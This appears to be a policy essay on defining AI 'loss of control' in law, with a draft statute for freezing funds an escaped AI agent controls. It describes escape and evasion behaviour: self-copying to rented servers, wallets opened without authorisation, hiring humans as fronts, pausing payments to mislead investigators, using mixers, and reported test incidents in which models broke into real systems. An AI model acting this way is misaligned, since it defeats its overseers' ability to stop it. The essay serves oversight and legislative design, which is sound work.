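| Apollo Research | Three grades, ranked by severity and persistence | Yes, above the lowest grade | None |

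Apollo's lowest grade, "deviation", means limited harm that people can put right. A bounded loss of control causes severe harm that people can eventually contain, and a strict loss of control causes extreme and permanent harm.

Hawley's definition of loss of control is so broad that a shop's chatbot would meet it by offering an unauthorised discount. That does little harm in a testing programme, which the bill would in any case end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. But Lieu's bill, written ten months later, includes some closely similar items in its test for an emergency order, such as a system changing its own safety restrictions without permission.

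### A goal that nobody intended

Under Lieu's bill, a loss-of-control scenario occurs when the goal a system pursues is "not a goal intended by the developer or operator". The bill lists four examples: disobeying instructions in a high-stakes setting, changing safety rules, subverting a monitoring or shutdown mechanism, and getting access to the model's own weights. The word "including" introduces the list, so other behaviour can count too.

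The definition has no harm threshold. A separate clause covers unintended conduct that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage, but the government needs only one ground for an order, so it would rarely have to prove the deaths or damage if it could show an unintended goal instead.

Proving an unintended goal is hard because people can describe the same conduct at different levels. Suppose a company tells an agent to cut its hosting costs, and the agent deletes the backups. The company can say it never wanted its backups deleted, while the developer can say the agent pursued exactly the goal it was given but chose a stupid way to reach it. Both descriptions are true, and the bill has no rule for choosing between them in court.

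A different problem is that the phrase "developer or operator" is ambiguous. When a criminal runs an agent that commits fraud on command, the operator intended the fraud and the developer did not. If the definition requires that neither of them intended the goal, this fraud is not a loss of control. If it requires only that one of them did not intend it, almost every misuse of an AI model counts as a loss of control.

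The bill's exclusion for "red-teaming or other structured testing" is also unclear. Red-teaming requires a controlled environment, so a test arguably stops being red-teaming once it accidentally lets a model onto the internet. But the bill doesn't define "other structured testing", so a company could argue that the exclusion still applies.

Each year the Secretary of Homeland Security must update by rule which companies and systems the law covers, taking account of any factor the Secretary considers relevant. The Secretary cannot use these updates to change what counts as an incident. Under the starting thresholds, a company must have earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous calendar year, which excludes a new developer however capable its model is. The system must also have used computing power that would cost more than $100 million at current cloud prices, so a fall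 in those prices could remove an old model from the law's coverage even though an escaped copy would be just as dangerous.

Yearly updates would fix such gaps quickly, but they would also let an official move a threshold to cover a company the government dislikes. California's SB 53 takes a more cautious approach, requiring the state's technology department to recommend new definitions each year but leaving the changes to the legislature.

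### The British amendments

Under the British proposals, a minister would need reasonable grounds to believe that an important network had suffered a security or operational compromise, that an AI system had caused or contributed to it, and that it posed a catastrophic risk. The minister would not need to establish the AI's goals. The AI could have acted "through autonomous or non-autonomous means", so the power would also cover an AI system following a hacker's instructions. The power would therefore apply to AI emergencies in general, including loss of control.

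Small changes in wording decide whether the power would cover a runaway agent. *Alex Sobel's amendment* (2026) covered only AI systems made available to many people in Britain or to providers of essential services, so it would probably not have covered an escaped agent that works for nobody. MPs debated the proposal on 16 June, according to Hansard's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026), but it did not become part of the bill.

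Lord Clement-Jones and two other peers tabled a revised version, which appears in the UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026). Under their wording, any AI system running in a data centre could cause the emergency. But the minister could shut down an individual system only if somebody had deployed it on a substantial scale. So to stop a single escaped agent, the minister would have to close the whole data centre, which might also hold hospital records.

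The peers also added a subsection on prison terms without renumbering the references after it, so the duty to tell a company about its right to go to the High Court now points to that subsection. A judge would probably see what they meant, but the mistake shows that precise drafting requires care as well as good definitions.

A separate amendment from Baroness Kidron sets "red lines" for AI products, one of which is autonomously "acquiring compute or other resources" to an extent that puts data at risk. This is closer to the financial problem than anything in Lieu's bill. But developers would have to show, before selling a product in Britain, that it could not cross this line. Almost any capable agent with a wallet can rent a server, so the red line would be much more useful for describing an escaped system than for deciding which products to allow.

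ControlAI, the campaign group behind Sobel's proposal, suggests in its *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* that the proposal could be the first law to define superintelligence, as AI that can compromise national security, escape human oversight and upend international stability. Those words appear only in the amendment's list of subjects for a report that ministers would have to publish every six months, and they do not affect when a minister could use the power.

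### Why the British government said no

On 11 September the Cabinet Office rejected the idea of an AI kill switch, saying that Britain "cannot simply turn AI off" (Lloyd, 2026, *UK Government rejects call for 'kill switch' to stop attack*). A spokesperson told the BBC that blocking models in Britain would not stop people developing or misusing them elsewhere. *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (Slashdot, 2026) quotes the BBC's report and Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who also thought that switching off access would do little to protect people.

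This is a strong objection to a British switch for models that run in American data centres. It is a weaker objection to freezing money, because Britain can order a British firm to freeze an agent's funds wherever the agent is running. The agent could still keep its money with firms outside Britain.

The government has not ruled out new powers over AI. A week before the rejection, *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* (Howse, 2026) reported that ministers were exploring ways to restrict access to AI systems that pose serious national security risks. The bill already lets ministers give directions to regulated organisations when national security is under threat. According to Hansard, the minister in the Lords called these directions "essential last-resort levers" and gave the example of making an organisation remove an intruder from its network.

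On 19 October the UK government tabled an amendment to help it learn how AI security incidents happen, with detailed rules to follow, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. In *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, Smith (2026) complains that a new government clause would give ministers very broad discretion to inspect and test AI companies anywhere in the world, and that Parliament has little time to examine the clause.

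Ministers seem to prefer a national security test, which doesn't require them to define loss of control and covers cases that nobody has foreseen. But British judges usually give ministers wide latitude on national security, so the owner of a frozen wallet would have few legal grounds to challenge the freeze.

### What an official could find out in an hour

The definitions draw on six kinds of fact: what people intended, what the system did, whether anyone authorised it, whether anyone can stop it, how much harm it has done and how long it will last. For a freeze, the useful facts are those an official can establish within hours and a judge can check afterwards.

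A test based on intent would be hard for an official to apply quickly and for a court to review later. The official would have to work out what the developer wanted and what goal the system was pursuing. The developer can say what it wanted, but it may be trying to avoid blame. Specialists would have to infer the system's goal from its logs, which can take weeks. A court could later hear from those specialists, but they might well disagree about how to describe the goal.

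Behaviour is much easier to establish. Server logs can show within minutes that a program copied itself to another host, a public blockchain shows when a wallet paid for the hosting, and judges can read the same records. But a security firm may have deployed an AI agent to break into its client's network, and that agent could look just like an escaped one in the logs.

Authorisation separates those two cases, and an official can check it by calling the client. Courts are also used to ruling on authorisation, because laws against hacking depend on it, but it can be hard to judge. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the US Supreme Court held that a police officer who looked up a licence plate for money had not broken such a law, because he was entitled to use the database and his reason for using it did not matter. Similarly, a company that gives an AI agent a bank card and a vague instruction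 may have authorised more than it intended.

An official can test directly whether anyone can stop the system. The company cancels the agent's access keys and orders it to shut down, and the official checks whether the payments continue. The attempt leaves a timestamped record that a judge can examine.

Harm is a poor trigger because it takes a long time to measure, and because the point of freezing an agent's money is to act before the agent does much damage. During the Commons debate recorded in Hansard, an MP put the cost of the 2025 cyberattack on Jaguar Land Rover at between £1.6 billion and £2.1 billion. The estimate was still uncertain by half a billion pounds the following year. Such an attack would clearly pass Lieu's $100 million threshold, but officials could argue for months about the cost of a smaller one.

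Nobody can establish persistence in the first hour, since it depends on what happens next. It is a more useful test when a judge decides whether to extend a freeze, because by the tenth day there should be evidence of whether copies are still running and whether earlier attempts to remove them worked.

### Testing the definitions on real cases

The best-known incidents of 2026, including the Hugging Face break-in, began inside tests. Anthropic described four others, involving its Claude models, in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026). The company had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet, and they broke into real systems. In one case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository.

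Anthropic judged that its models had behaved badly because they discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment. The models had been set the task of breaking into computers, and they were doing it. A definition of loss of control that depends on unintended goals therefore fits this case poorly, even though Anthropic thought something had gone wrong.

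Two invented cases test whether the definitions are too broad. In one, a fraudster tells an agent to send fake invoices, and it obeys every order, including an order to stop. In the other, an investment firm's trading agent malfunctions, buying high and selling low, and costs clients $150 million before staff switch it off 20 minutes later. Something similar happened without modern AI in August 2012, when faulty software at the American broker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes.

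The table also includes the runaway agent that is renting servers with a wallet its company never knew about. It leaves out the company-size and model-cost rules in Lieu's bill. Courts have not yet interpreted most of this wording, so the entries are interpretations of the text.

| Definition | Hugging Face break-in | Claude incidents | Fraudster's agent | Faulty trading agent | Runaway agent, first hour |
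|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Probably not, because of the testing exclusion | Probably not, for the same reason | Depends on the word "or" | Yes, because of the losses | Yes |
| Hawley's bill | Yes | Yes | Unclear | Yes | Yes |
| SB 53 | No, nobody was hurt | No, nobody was hurt | No | No | Probably not |
| UK amendments | Probably not | Probably not | Only if it threatens a catastrophe | Only if it threatens a catastrophe | Only if it threatens a catastrophe |
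| International AI Safety Report | No | No | No | No | Possibly |
| Apollo Research | Deviation | Deviation | No | Deviation, or worse if the losses spread | Deviation |
| Nobody responsible can stop it | Apparently not | Apparently not | No | No | Yes |

Hawley's definition covers the runaway agent, but also the trading agent, whose owner needs an engineer and perhaps a lawyer, not a freeze on its accounts. SB 53 and the British amendments exclude minor cases by requiring injury or a risk of catastrophe, so they would probably also miss the runaway agent when its money would be easiest to freeze. The International AI Safety Report's definition comes closer, but an official could seldom know in the first hour that regaining control would be extremely costly.

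The last row gives the most useful answers for a freeze. It leaves the fraudster to the police and the trading firm to its regulator. It also excludes the Hugging Face and Claude incidents. These were serious security failures that deserved investigation, but the companies were still running the models and, as far as is known, could switch them off once they understood what was happening.

### Precise tests and open ones

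Supporters of a precise definition want one that a bank's lawyer can apply during an emergency. Companies would know what conduct to avoid, and judges could compare the definition with the evidence. But a precise definition will miss some cases, such as those left out by Lieu's testing exclusion and Sobel's requirement that a system have users. An escaped system might also read the statute and avoid meeting the definition. If the law defined an escape as copying to more than five servers, for example, a capable agent could stop at five.

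Those who want an open definition say that officials can deal with cases of AI loss of control only if the law lets them judge what counts as one. Researchers do not yet agree on what loss of control looks like, and the term covers very different situations. A briefing from the House of Lords Library distinguishes active loss of control, in which a system undermines human oversight, from passive loss of control, in which people stop exercising oversight because the system is too fast or complex, or because they trust it too much. A definition that listed suspicious acts would probably cover only the active kind.

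An open definition covers too much conduct. AI systems break their operators' instructions every day, mostly in trivial ways. If each breach counts as a loss of control, a minister can nearly always find a lawful reason to act against a chosen company while ignoring its competitors. A court would have to find that the definition was met. The company could still argue that the government had singled it out unfairly, as Bank Mellat did in Britain, but the bank waited four years for its final ruling.

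A gap in a precise definition is usually easier to repair than the damage from an open-ended one. If an incident falls outside the emergency power, the government can still ask a judge for an ordinary order, but an open-ended definition can cause harm before anyone has time to object. For a power over other people's money, it is therefore safer to err on the side of precision, provided the law lets the government reach a judge quickly.

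### Asking whether anyone can stop it

A compromise would require officials to point to observable signs of an escape, such as unauthorised copies of the system on rented servers or payments from a wallet that nobody admits to opening. They would also need to find that the person responsible for the system cannot stop it, which would distinguish an emergency from an ordinary fault.

The two requirements, signs of lost control and a failed attempt to stop the agent, cannot both be met before the freeze. If a company orders its agent to shut down while the agent can still spend, the order may warn the agent to move its money. The signs alone would therefore have to justify a freeze of a few hours. The company would try to stop the agent during that time, and the official could extend the freeze only with evidence that the attempt had failed.

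The finding depends on identifying the responsible person, which can be difficult. A developer that has published a model's weights cannot stop the copies people download, but that does not mean every copy has escaped. The responsible person for each copy has to be whoever is running it. Some agents may have no such person. The House of Lords Library notes that people might deliberately design a system to be hard to control. Someone who releases an agent that nobody can shut down may then disappear. A law could treat the test as met if a reasonable search finds nobody able to stop the system.

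Companies may also give false answers. A developer that fears bad publicity could insist that it has the agent under control. A fraudster could claim that the agent had escaped, to blame it for the theft. The official can partly check both stories by watching whether payments stop after the shutdown order. If they stop at once, somebody probably had control. But the agent could also pause payments for a few days to mislead investigators, so a pause shouldn't be enough to prove that the danger is over.

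Another weakness of the test is that the official cannot make the finding if a company is able to stop its agent but refuses. This limit is probably right for a freeze power, because a court can order a known company to act and punish it for disobeying. But it would be a serious omission in a general kill-switch law, which has to deal with defiant companies.

An agent could also hire a person to open an account for it. As its owner, that person could truthfully say that the account was under control while following the agent's instructions about every payment. An official would have to show who was directing the money. Courts regularly do this with shell companies, but rarely within a few hours.

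The list of signs will need updating more often than the rest of the law. The law could reasonably let a technical body such as Britain's AI Security Institute revise the list, as long as only the legislature could remove the requirement that nobody responsible can stop the system. A bad addition might then cause some mistaken freezes of a few hours, but it could not extend the power to systems that their owners control.

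### The incident data that is missing

The argument about definitions continues partly because so few cases are public. The most valuable evidence would be incident reports that record when the first warning sign appeared, when staff noticed it, what they did to stop the system and whether that worked. If ordinary shutdown nearly always succeeds within minutes, a freeze power will seldom be needed and its trigger can be narrow. If systems keep running after a shutdown order, and the signs on the list did not appear beforehand, supporters of an open definition will have a much stronger case.

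Current proposals would collect only part of this. Lieu's bill uses the same definition for reports as for orders, so its testing exclusion would probably keep both the Hugging Face break-in and the Claude incidents out of the record. The bill also exempts the non-public information in companies' reports from freedom of information laws, which would keep outside researchers from checking it. SB 53 requires the state to publish anonymized summaries from 2027, but they will usually omit escapes that hurt nobody.

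British legislators have proposed reporting rules that would suit this purpose better. In February 2026 the Conservative MP Ben Spencer proposed that organisations report new kinds of failure involving machine learning, even when they had prevented the harm, according to TheyWorkForYou's *Clause 15* (2026). An amendment debated in June would have sent technical details of AI incidents to the AI Security Institute within 72 hours. In the Lords, Baroness Harding proposed a duty to report near misses of all kinds, also within 72 hours. Near-miss reports would show how often warning signs appear while people still have control, and so how many innocent accounts a freeze might catch.

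Governments could test the definitions sooner by giving the logs from the 2026 incidents, along with some invented cases, to separate groups of officials, engineers and retired judges. Each group would have two hours to apply one of the definitions, and the organisers would compare the answers. If the groups agreed on whether anyone could stop a system but not on what goal it was pursuing, legislators would have a good reason to leave goals out of the trigger. If they disagreed about both, the proposed compromise would be no more precise than the definitions it was meant to replace.

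## A worked draft of a narrow power to freeze AI-controlled funds

A good definition of an escaped AI system still needs a workable law around it. The twelve clauses below illustrate what a narrow law might look like, though no legislature has considered them. They are written as American law and borrow from two existing emergency powers, one over failing financial firms and one over the electricity grid.

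### Taking over a failing firm in a day

Title II of the Dodd-Frank Act lets the US government take over and wind up a financial firm whose collapse would endanger the economy. Congress passed it in 2010, after regulators had improvised a series of rescues. The U.S. Code's *Title 12—Banks and Banking* sets out the procedure.

1. Two-thirds of the Federal Reserve's governors and two-thirds of the board of the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures bank deposits, recommend the takeover in writing. They must explain why ordinary bankruptcy would not do. Other bodies replace the FDIC in this vote if the firm is a broker or an insurer.
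2. The Treasury Secretary, after consulting the president, makes seven findings. These include that the firm has defaulted or is in danger of it, that its failure would seriously harm financial stability, and that no private rescue is available.
3. If the firm's directors object, the Secretary petitions a federal court in Washington under seal. The firm can oppose the petition at a confidential hearing.
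4. The judge has 24 hours to rule, and considers only whether the firm is a financial company and is failing. The Secretary wins unless those findings are "arbitrary and capricious", and can correct and refile a rejected petition at once. If the judge does not rule in time, the government wins automatically.
5. The FDIC takes over. An appeal does not suspend the takeover, which ends after three years. The FDIC can extend it by a year, and by another with the Treasury's agreement, if it certifies the need to Congress. After that, only unfinished lawsuits can prolong it.

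The court is a weak check. A judge has one day to understand a huge firm, cannot question five of the seven findings, and loses the chance to object once the day is over. Congress limited the review because creditors might pull out their money while the judge deliberated.

The government appears never to have used Title II. When Silicon Valley Bank and two other large banks failed in 2023, regulators relied on the FDIC's older powers over insured banks. GAO's *Financial Company Bankruptcies* (2025), a report from Congress's audit office, found that 15 years after receiving the Title II power, the FDIC was still developing its ability to use it, partly in response to a 2023 internal audit.

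One of those older powers, the systemic risk exception, needs approval from the same two boards and the Treasury Secretary, and regulators have used it repeatedly. In 2008 they used it to guarantee part of a $306 billion pool of Citigroup's assets, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). According to the website Legis1, they also used it to justify two programmes open to all banks, including healthy ones, and Congress ruled out such programmes in 2010. Requiring several signatures did not stop officials from stretching a loosely worded power once they all agreed. The requirement probably works better against a single official who has made a mistake or holds a grudge.

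### Fifteen days for the power grid

Congress added section 215A to the Federal Power Act in December 2015. It covers physical attacks, cyberattacks, electromagnetic pulses and solar storms that threaten the grid. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Internal Procedures for Issuance of a Grid Security Emergency Order* (2018), the president must first identify the emergency in writing. The Secretary of Energy can then order power companies to take whatever measures the Secretary judges necessary to protect or restore the grid.

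An order lasts at most 15 days. The Secretary can reissue it only if the president states again in writing that the emergency continues or that the measures are still required. A company can petition at any time to end the order by showing that the danger has passed and that the company has done enough. The Energy Department will not penalize a company for breaking grid rules by obeying an order, unless the company was grossly negligent.

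The rules weaken the time limit by setting no maximum number of reissues. They also let the president justify a reissue by saying that the measures are still needed, without having to say that the emergency continues.

The Energy Department appears never to have issued an order under section 215A. It has often used section 202(c) of the same act, which allows orders in an emergency arising from a shortage of electricity "or other causes" and does not require the president to act first. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Power Act* (2026) counts 39 events that led to such orders between 2000 and October 2026. Most involved the weather, but in May 2025, a week before a Michigan coal plant was due to close, the department ordered it to stay open, then renewed the order every 90 days.

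Neither the plant's owner nor the grid operator had asked for help. *The President and the Power Grid*, a law review essay, says the department had never before issued such an order on its own initiative, and that the owner had lost $135 million on the plant by the end of the year. A federal appeals court threw out one of the Michigan orders in September 2026, 16 months after the first was issued. It held that section 202(c) covers only risks that require an immediate response from the department.

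President Trump also did not use section 215A in August 2026, when he declared an emergency over foreign-made grid equipment. He relied on IEEPA instead, according to King & Spalding's *President Declares National Emergency to Secure U.S. Bulk-Power System*. This is weak evidence that he was avoiding the 15-day limit, because a lasting ban on buying equipment would not fit into 15-day orders. The coal plant is a better warning, because officials could still use a looser power in the same act after Congress had written a careful emergency power over the grid.

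### Starting a freeze

The draft begins with what officials must find and whose money they can reach.

1. *Trigger.* The Treasury and a technical agency that tests AI models may hold funds if they have reasonable grounds to believe that an AI system can spend them. They must also have reasonable grounds to believe that the system, without authority from the person running it, has copied itself to another computer, broken into a computer or account, or opened a new account or wallet. Specific evidence, beyond an automated alert, must link the funds to that system.
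2. *Shutdown test.* The agencies must ask the person running the system to stop it. The hold ends after six hours unless the attempt has failed, the person refuses to try, or a reasonable search has found nobody who can stop it.
3. *Two signatures.* The heads of both agencies must sign an order that states the evidence for each part of the trigger.
4. *Scope.* The order must list each account or wallet, and may cover only funds that the system can spend. The owner may still pay wages, taxes and bills for essential services such as medical care and electricity, once a bank employee has checked the payment with a human.

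*AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) advises deciding in advance which "red lines" or triggers activate an emergency plan, and the trigger in this draft follows that advice. It lists acts and leaves out phrases such as IEEPA's "unusual and extraordinary threat", which American judges have been unwilling to test. It also leaves out unauthorised purchases. Denton mentions a journalist whose AI agent spent $31 on a dozen eggs without asking him, and a law that treated this purchase as an escape would cover a large share of ordinary software faults.

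The shutdown test has no close precedent in the law on freezing assets. It comes from the comparison of definitions of loss of control. "The person running it" means whoever operates that particular copy.

The two-signature requirement is modeled on Title II. It guards against what happened in the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, in which the official negotiating the contract also wrote the risk assessment. But both agency heads would answer to the president, so the requirement would catch errors more reliably than political abuse.

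The exception for wages and essential bills resembles the licences in British sanctions law, and would prevent the hardship Canada's order caused when it blocked joint accounts and a mortgage. An escaped agent could try to exploit the exception by inventing employees, so the bank should pay only people the business was paying before the escape.

### Keeping the money frozen

After the first hours, the draft moves the decision from the agencies to a judge.

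5. *Hold.* A hold lasts at most 72 hours. The agencies must give the account holder their reasons as soon as it takes effect, and must apply to a court within 48 hours if they want to keep the money frozen. They may not hold the same funds again, or hold other funds of the same known owner, without a judge's approval.
6. *Court order.* The judge must rule by the 72nd hour and may freeze the funds for 14 days. The agencies must prove that the facts in the trigger are probably true and that the person running the system still cannot or will not stop it. The judge decides those facts afresh but gives weight to the agencies' view of the danger. The owner can ask for a hearing at any time.
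7. *Extension.* The judge may add 14 days at a time, but only on facts that the agencies could not have presented before.
8. *Release.* If the agencies or the court miss a deadline, the firm holding the money must lift the freeze without waiting for an instruction. An owner who shows that the system can no longer spend the money gets it back immediately.

The short hold followed by a higher standard of proof comes from Britain's former law on terrorist assets, and the 14 days match the usual limit on an American court order made without notice. The rule on new facts codifies the holding of *SEC v. Sloan*.

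The new-facts rule could be dangerous if the agent went idle and the agencies could report only that the danger was unchanged. A fresh test showing that copies of the agent were still running should therefore count as a new fact. The agencies would have to keep investigating but would not have to wait for the agent to act again.

Clause 6 gives the judge 24 hours to rule, as Title II does. If the judge doesn't rule in time, the government wins under Title II, but the owner wins under clause 8. The government has less need to win by default here because the hold has already stopped the money from moving, and a freeze that continued by default would give the agencies no reason to hurry.

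The drawback is that if a deadline were missed, the money in a wallet with no human owner would go back to the escaped agent. Courts would need a judge on call every day of the year. Within the first 14 days, the government should also ask for an ordinary order placing unclaimed money in the court's custody.

Releasing frozen funds is much less risky when the owner is known. If the bank closes the agent's access and gives the company that owns the money new passwords, the agent can no longer spend it, and the company can have it back within hours. Officials would have to watch for people hired to pose as the owner. Denton notes that GPT-4 hired a person in 2023 to solve an online test meant to keep out bots.

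### Paying for mistakes and ending the power

The remaining clauses deal with mistakes, misuse and expiry.

9. *Compensation.* The Treasury must pay for losses caused by a mistaken freeze, even if officials acted in good faith. Firms that obey an order are not liable for doing so unless they are grossly negligent.
10. *Data.* Officials may use information obtained under the law only to find the system and its funds or to settle claims to the money. A judge may allow another use if somebody's life is in immediate danger. The agencies must delete the records 90 days after a freeze ends, unless a claim is still open.
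11. *Reviewer and reports.* An independent reviewer reads each order within an hour and can cancel one that does not meet the trigger. The agencies publish the legal basis for every order within a day, and every three months report how many accounts they froze, for how long and how many wrongly.
12. *End dates.* Sixty days after the first hold over an escape, the agencies may impose no new holds over it unless Congress approves. They may not use another emergency law to freeze the same funds on the same facts. The whole law expires after three years unless Congress enacts it again.

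Clause 9 applies Ackerman's plan for compensating innocent detainees to frozen accounts. Unlike the British rule, it does not require a person to prove bad faith to win damages. Its protection for banks comes from section 215A. Without that protection, a bank's lawyers might spend the first hour deciding whether to obey a freeze order.

The data clause resembles Germany's ban on using motorway toll records for anything other than tolls, but it adds an exception for cases like the one in which detectives could not use the records to trace a gunman. The clause is a response to Canada's order, which let the police receive private bank records without limiting how they used them.

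The reviewer's job resembles that of the overseers who check searches of SWIFT data. In the United States, the president would probably have to appoint anyone with power to cancel an order, which would make the reviewer less independent. Publication would still help because outsiders could see the government's legal argument immediately, which they could not do with the June 2026 order against Anthropic's models.

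The last clause is there because presidents kept export controls and tariffs going under other laws after a deadline. The law may go unused, like Title II and section 215A, and Congress would then have no cases to examine when it decides after three years whether to renew it. Wasil and colleagues recommend regular emergency drills. If the agencies had to publish the results, Congress would at least know how long it took to get two signatures and whether a bank could carry out an order in the middle of the night.

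### Four cases, hour by hour

Only the escaped agent in the table below should lose access to its money for long. In the table's last case, a protest group collects donations through an AI agent. The agent opens a new wallet after a crowdfunding site closes the group's page.

| Case | Hour 1 | Hour 6 | Hour 72 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escaped agent renting servers | Both agencies sign, and the stablecoin issuer freezes the wallet | The shutdown attempt has failed, so the hold continues | A judge freezes the wallet for 14 days |
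| Fraudster's obedient agent | Officials might mistake it for an escape and impose a hold | The agent has stopped on command, so the hold ends | Police have used an ordinary warrant |
| Faulty trading agent | Staff have already switched it off | No hold | A regulator is investigating the losses |
| Protest group's donation agent | No hold, because the group authorised the wallet | Any mistaken hold ends once the group shows that it can stop the agent | No hold |

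In the escaped agent's case, the company reports at hour zero that its agent is ignoring instructions. Server logs show an unauthorised copy at a hosting firm, and the blockchain shows that the payment for it came from a wallet nobody at the company opened. Those records satisfy the trigger. By the second hour the reviewer has read the order, and by the third the company has cancelled the agent's access and told it to stop. Copies elsewhere keep running and trying to make payments.

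The agencies certify at the sixth hour that the shutdown has failed. By the tenth hour the company has new passwords for its own bank account and can use it again, so only the unknown wallet remains frozen. The agencies apply to the court by the 48th hour, and the judge rules a day later. If the copies are still running two weeks after that, a new test supports an extension.

The words "without authority from the person running it" exclude the fraudster's agent, because the fraudster told it to open accounts and send invoices. Officials may not know that in the first hour and might reasonably mistake a burst of new accounts for an escape, but the shutdown test should correct the mistake. An official can't justify keeping the hold by arguing that the model's developer never authorised fraud, because the developer isn't running that copy. A fraudster's refusal to stop the agent doesn't satisfy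 the trigger either, since a refusal matters only if the agent has acted without authority.

The trading agent used only the account that its firm had given it, so it did none of the acts listed in the trigger. The $150 million loss was a result, not an act, so a judge could look at the list and reject an official's argument that nobody had authorised the loss. The case for a hold would be stronger if the agent had opened an account with another broker to keep trading, but a hold would still fail the shutdown test because staff switched the agent off within 20 minutes.

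The protest group is the most worrying case, because a government might want to stretch the law to reach it. An official could claim that the group's leaders had never approved the new wallet, and that a short search had found nobody in charge because the volunteers were anonymous. The group could rebut the second claim by pausing the agent for a minute. To guard against the first, the law should say that a general instruction to keep collecting donations counts as authority to open a wallet.

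The draft could still do harm here. A six-hour hold on the morning of a march might leave the group unable to pay for buses, and compensation months later would come too late for the march. The reviewer might cancel the hold within the hour, and Clause 5 would stop officials from repeating it on the group's other wallets. But any rule that lets officials act before anyone checks their evidence leaves room for a dishonest first order.

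### How each side would change the draft

Supporters of a fast, broad power would start by adding "or any other sign that the system is out of control" to the trigger's list of acts. They would probably also let one agency act alone, lengthen the hold to 30 days and restore Title II's rule that the government wins if the judge doesn't rule in time. That last change has the strongest argument, because without it a clerk's mistake could release money to an escaped agent. The wording added to the trigger would do the most damage, because it would let officials freeze the funds of both the trading firm and the protest group.

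People who favour strict limits would want Congress to vote sooner, perhaps after 30 days instead of 60, and some would add Ackerman's requirement that each renewal win a larger majority. They might also require the reviewer's approval before a hold begins, which would add little delay if the agencies had practised it. They would probably keep the court clauses unchanged.

Opponents of any new power would delete the hold and have a judge freeze the money from the start, by telephone if necessary. That would leave only a modest change to ordinary law and remove the danger of a dishonest first order. It would also give the agent an extra hour or two to move its funds, and nobody has published data on how often that time would matter.

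### What a freeze cannot reach

No version of the draft could freeze cryptocurrency such as ether in a wallet whose keys only the agent holds. Stablecoin issuers do freeze their coins, so *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors* (Marino and Juels, 2026) goes too far in claiming that accounts on a blockchain can never be frozen. The paper identifies exchanges and custodial wallets, where a company keeps the keys for its customers, as places where a government can still intervene.

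An agent may be able to avoid those places too. Marino and Juels describe exchanges that barely check identities or operate in countries without rules. They also describe mixers, which are programs that pool many users' coins to hide where each payment came from. An agent that can earn its own money does not need its company's bank account. Marino and Juels give the example of Terminal of Truths, an agent that promoted a novelty token online until its own holdings were worth more than $1 million.

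The obstacle to freezing accounts abroad is legal rather than technical. An American order binds firms under American jurisdiction, and a foreign bank may need an order from its own courts. Other governments could agree to copy American orders, but they would then copy mistaken ones too. A safer agreement would let each country impose its own 72-hour hold and require its own judge to see the evidence.

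The draft does not cover funds whose controller is unknown unless specific evidence links them to an escaped AI system. Investigators may strongly suspect a wallet that receives money from a mixer soon after an escape, but hundreds of other people may have used the same mixer that day. Freezing every suspect wallet would also lock those people out of their own money, so the draft allows some of the system's funds to go unfrozen.

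Even a successful freeze may take effect slowly. If the agent has paid a month's rent in advance, its servers will keep running until the month ends unless the hosting firms shut them down at officials' request. The power also depends on someone reporting the agent. New York's RAISE Act gives large AI developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, as Zhang and colleagues note. That is too slow for a freeze, so the law would need a separate duty to report a missing agent with access to funds within an hour of noticing it is gone.
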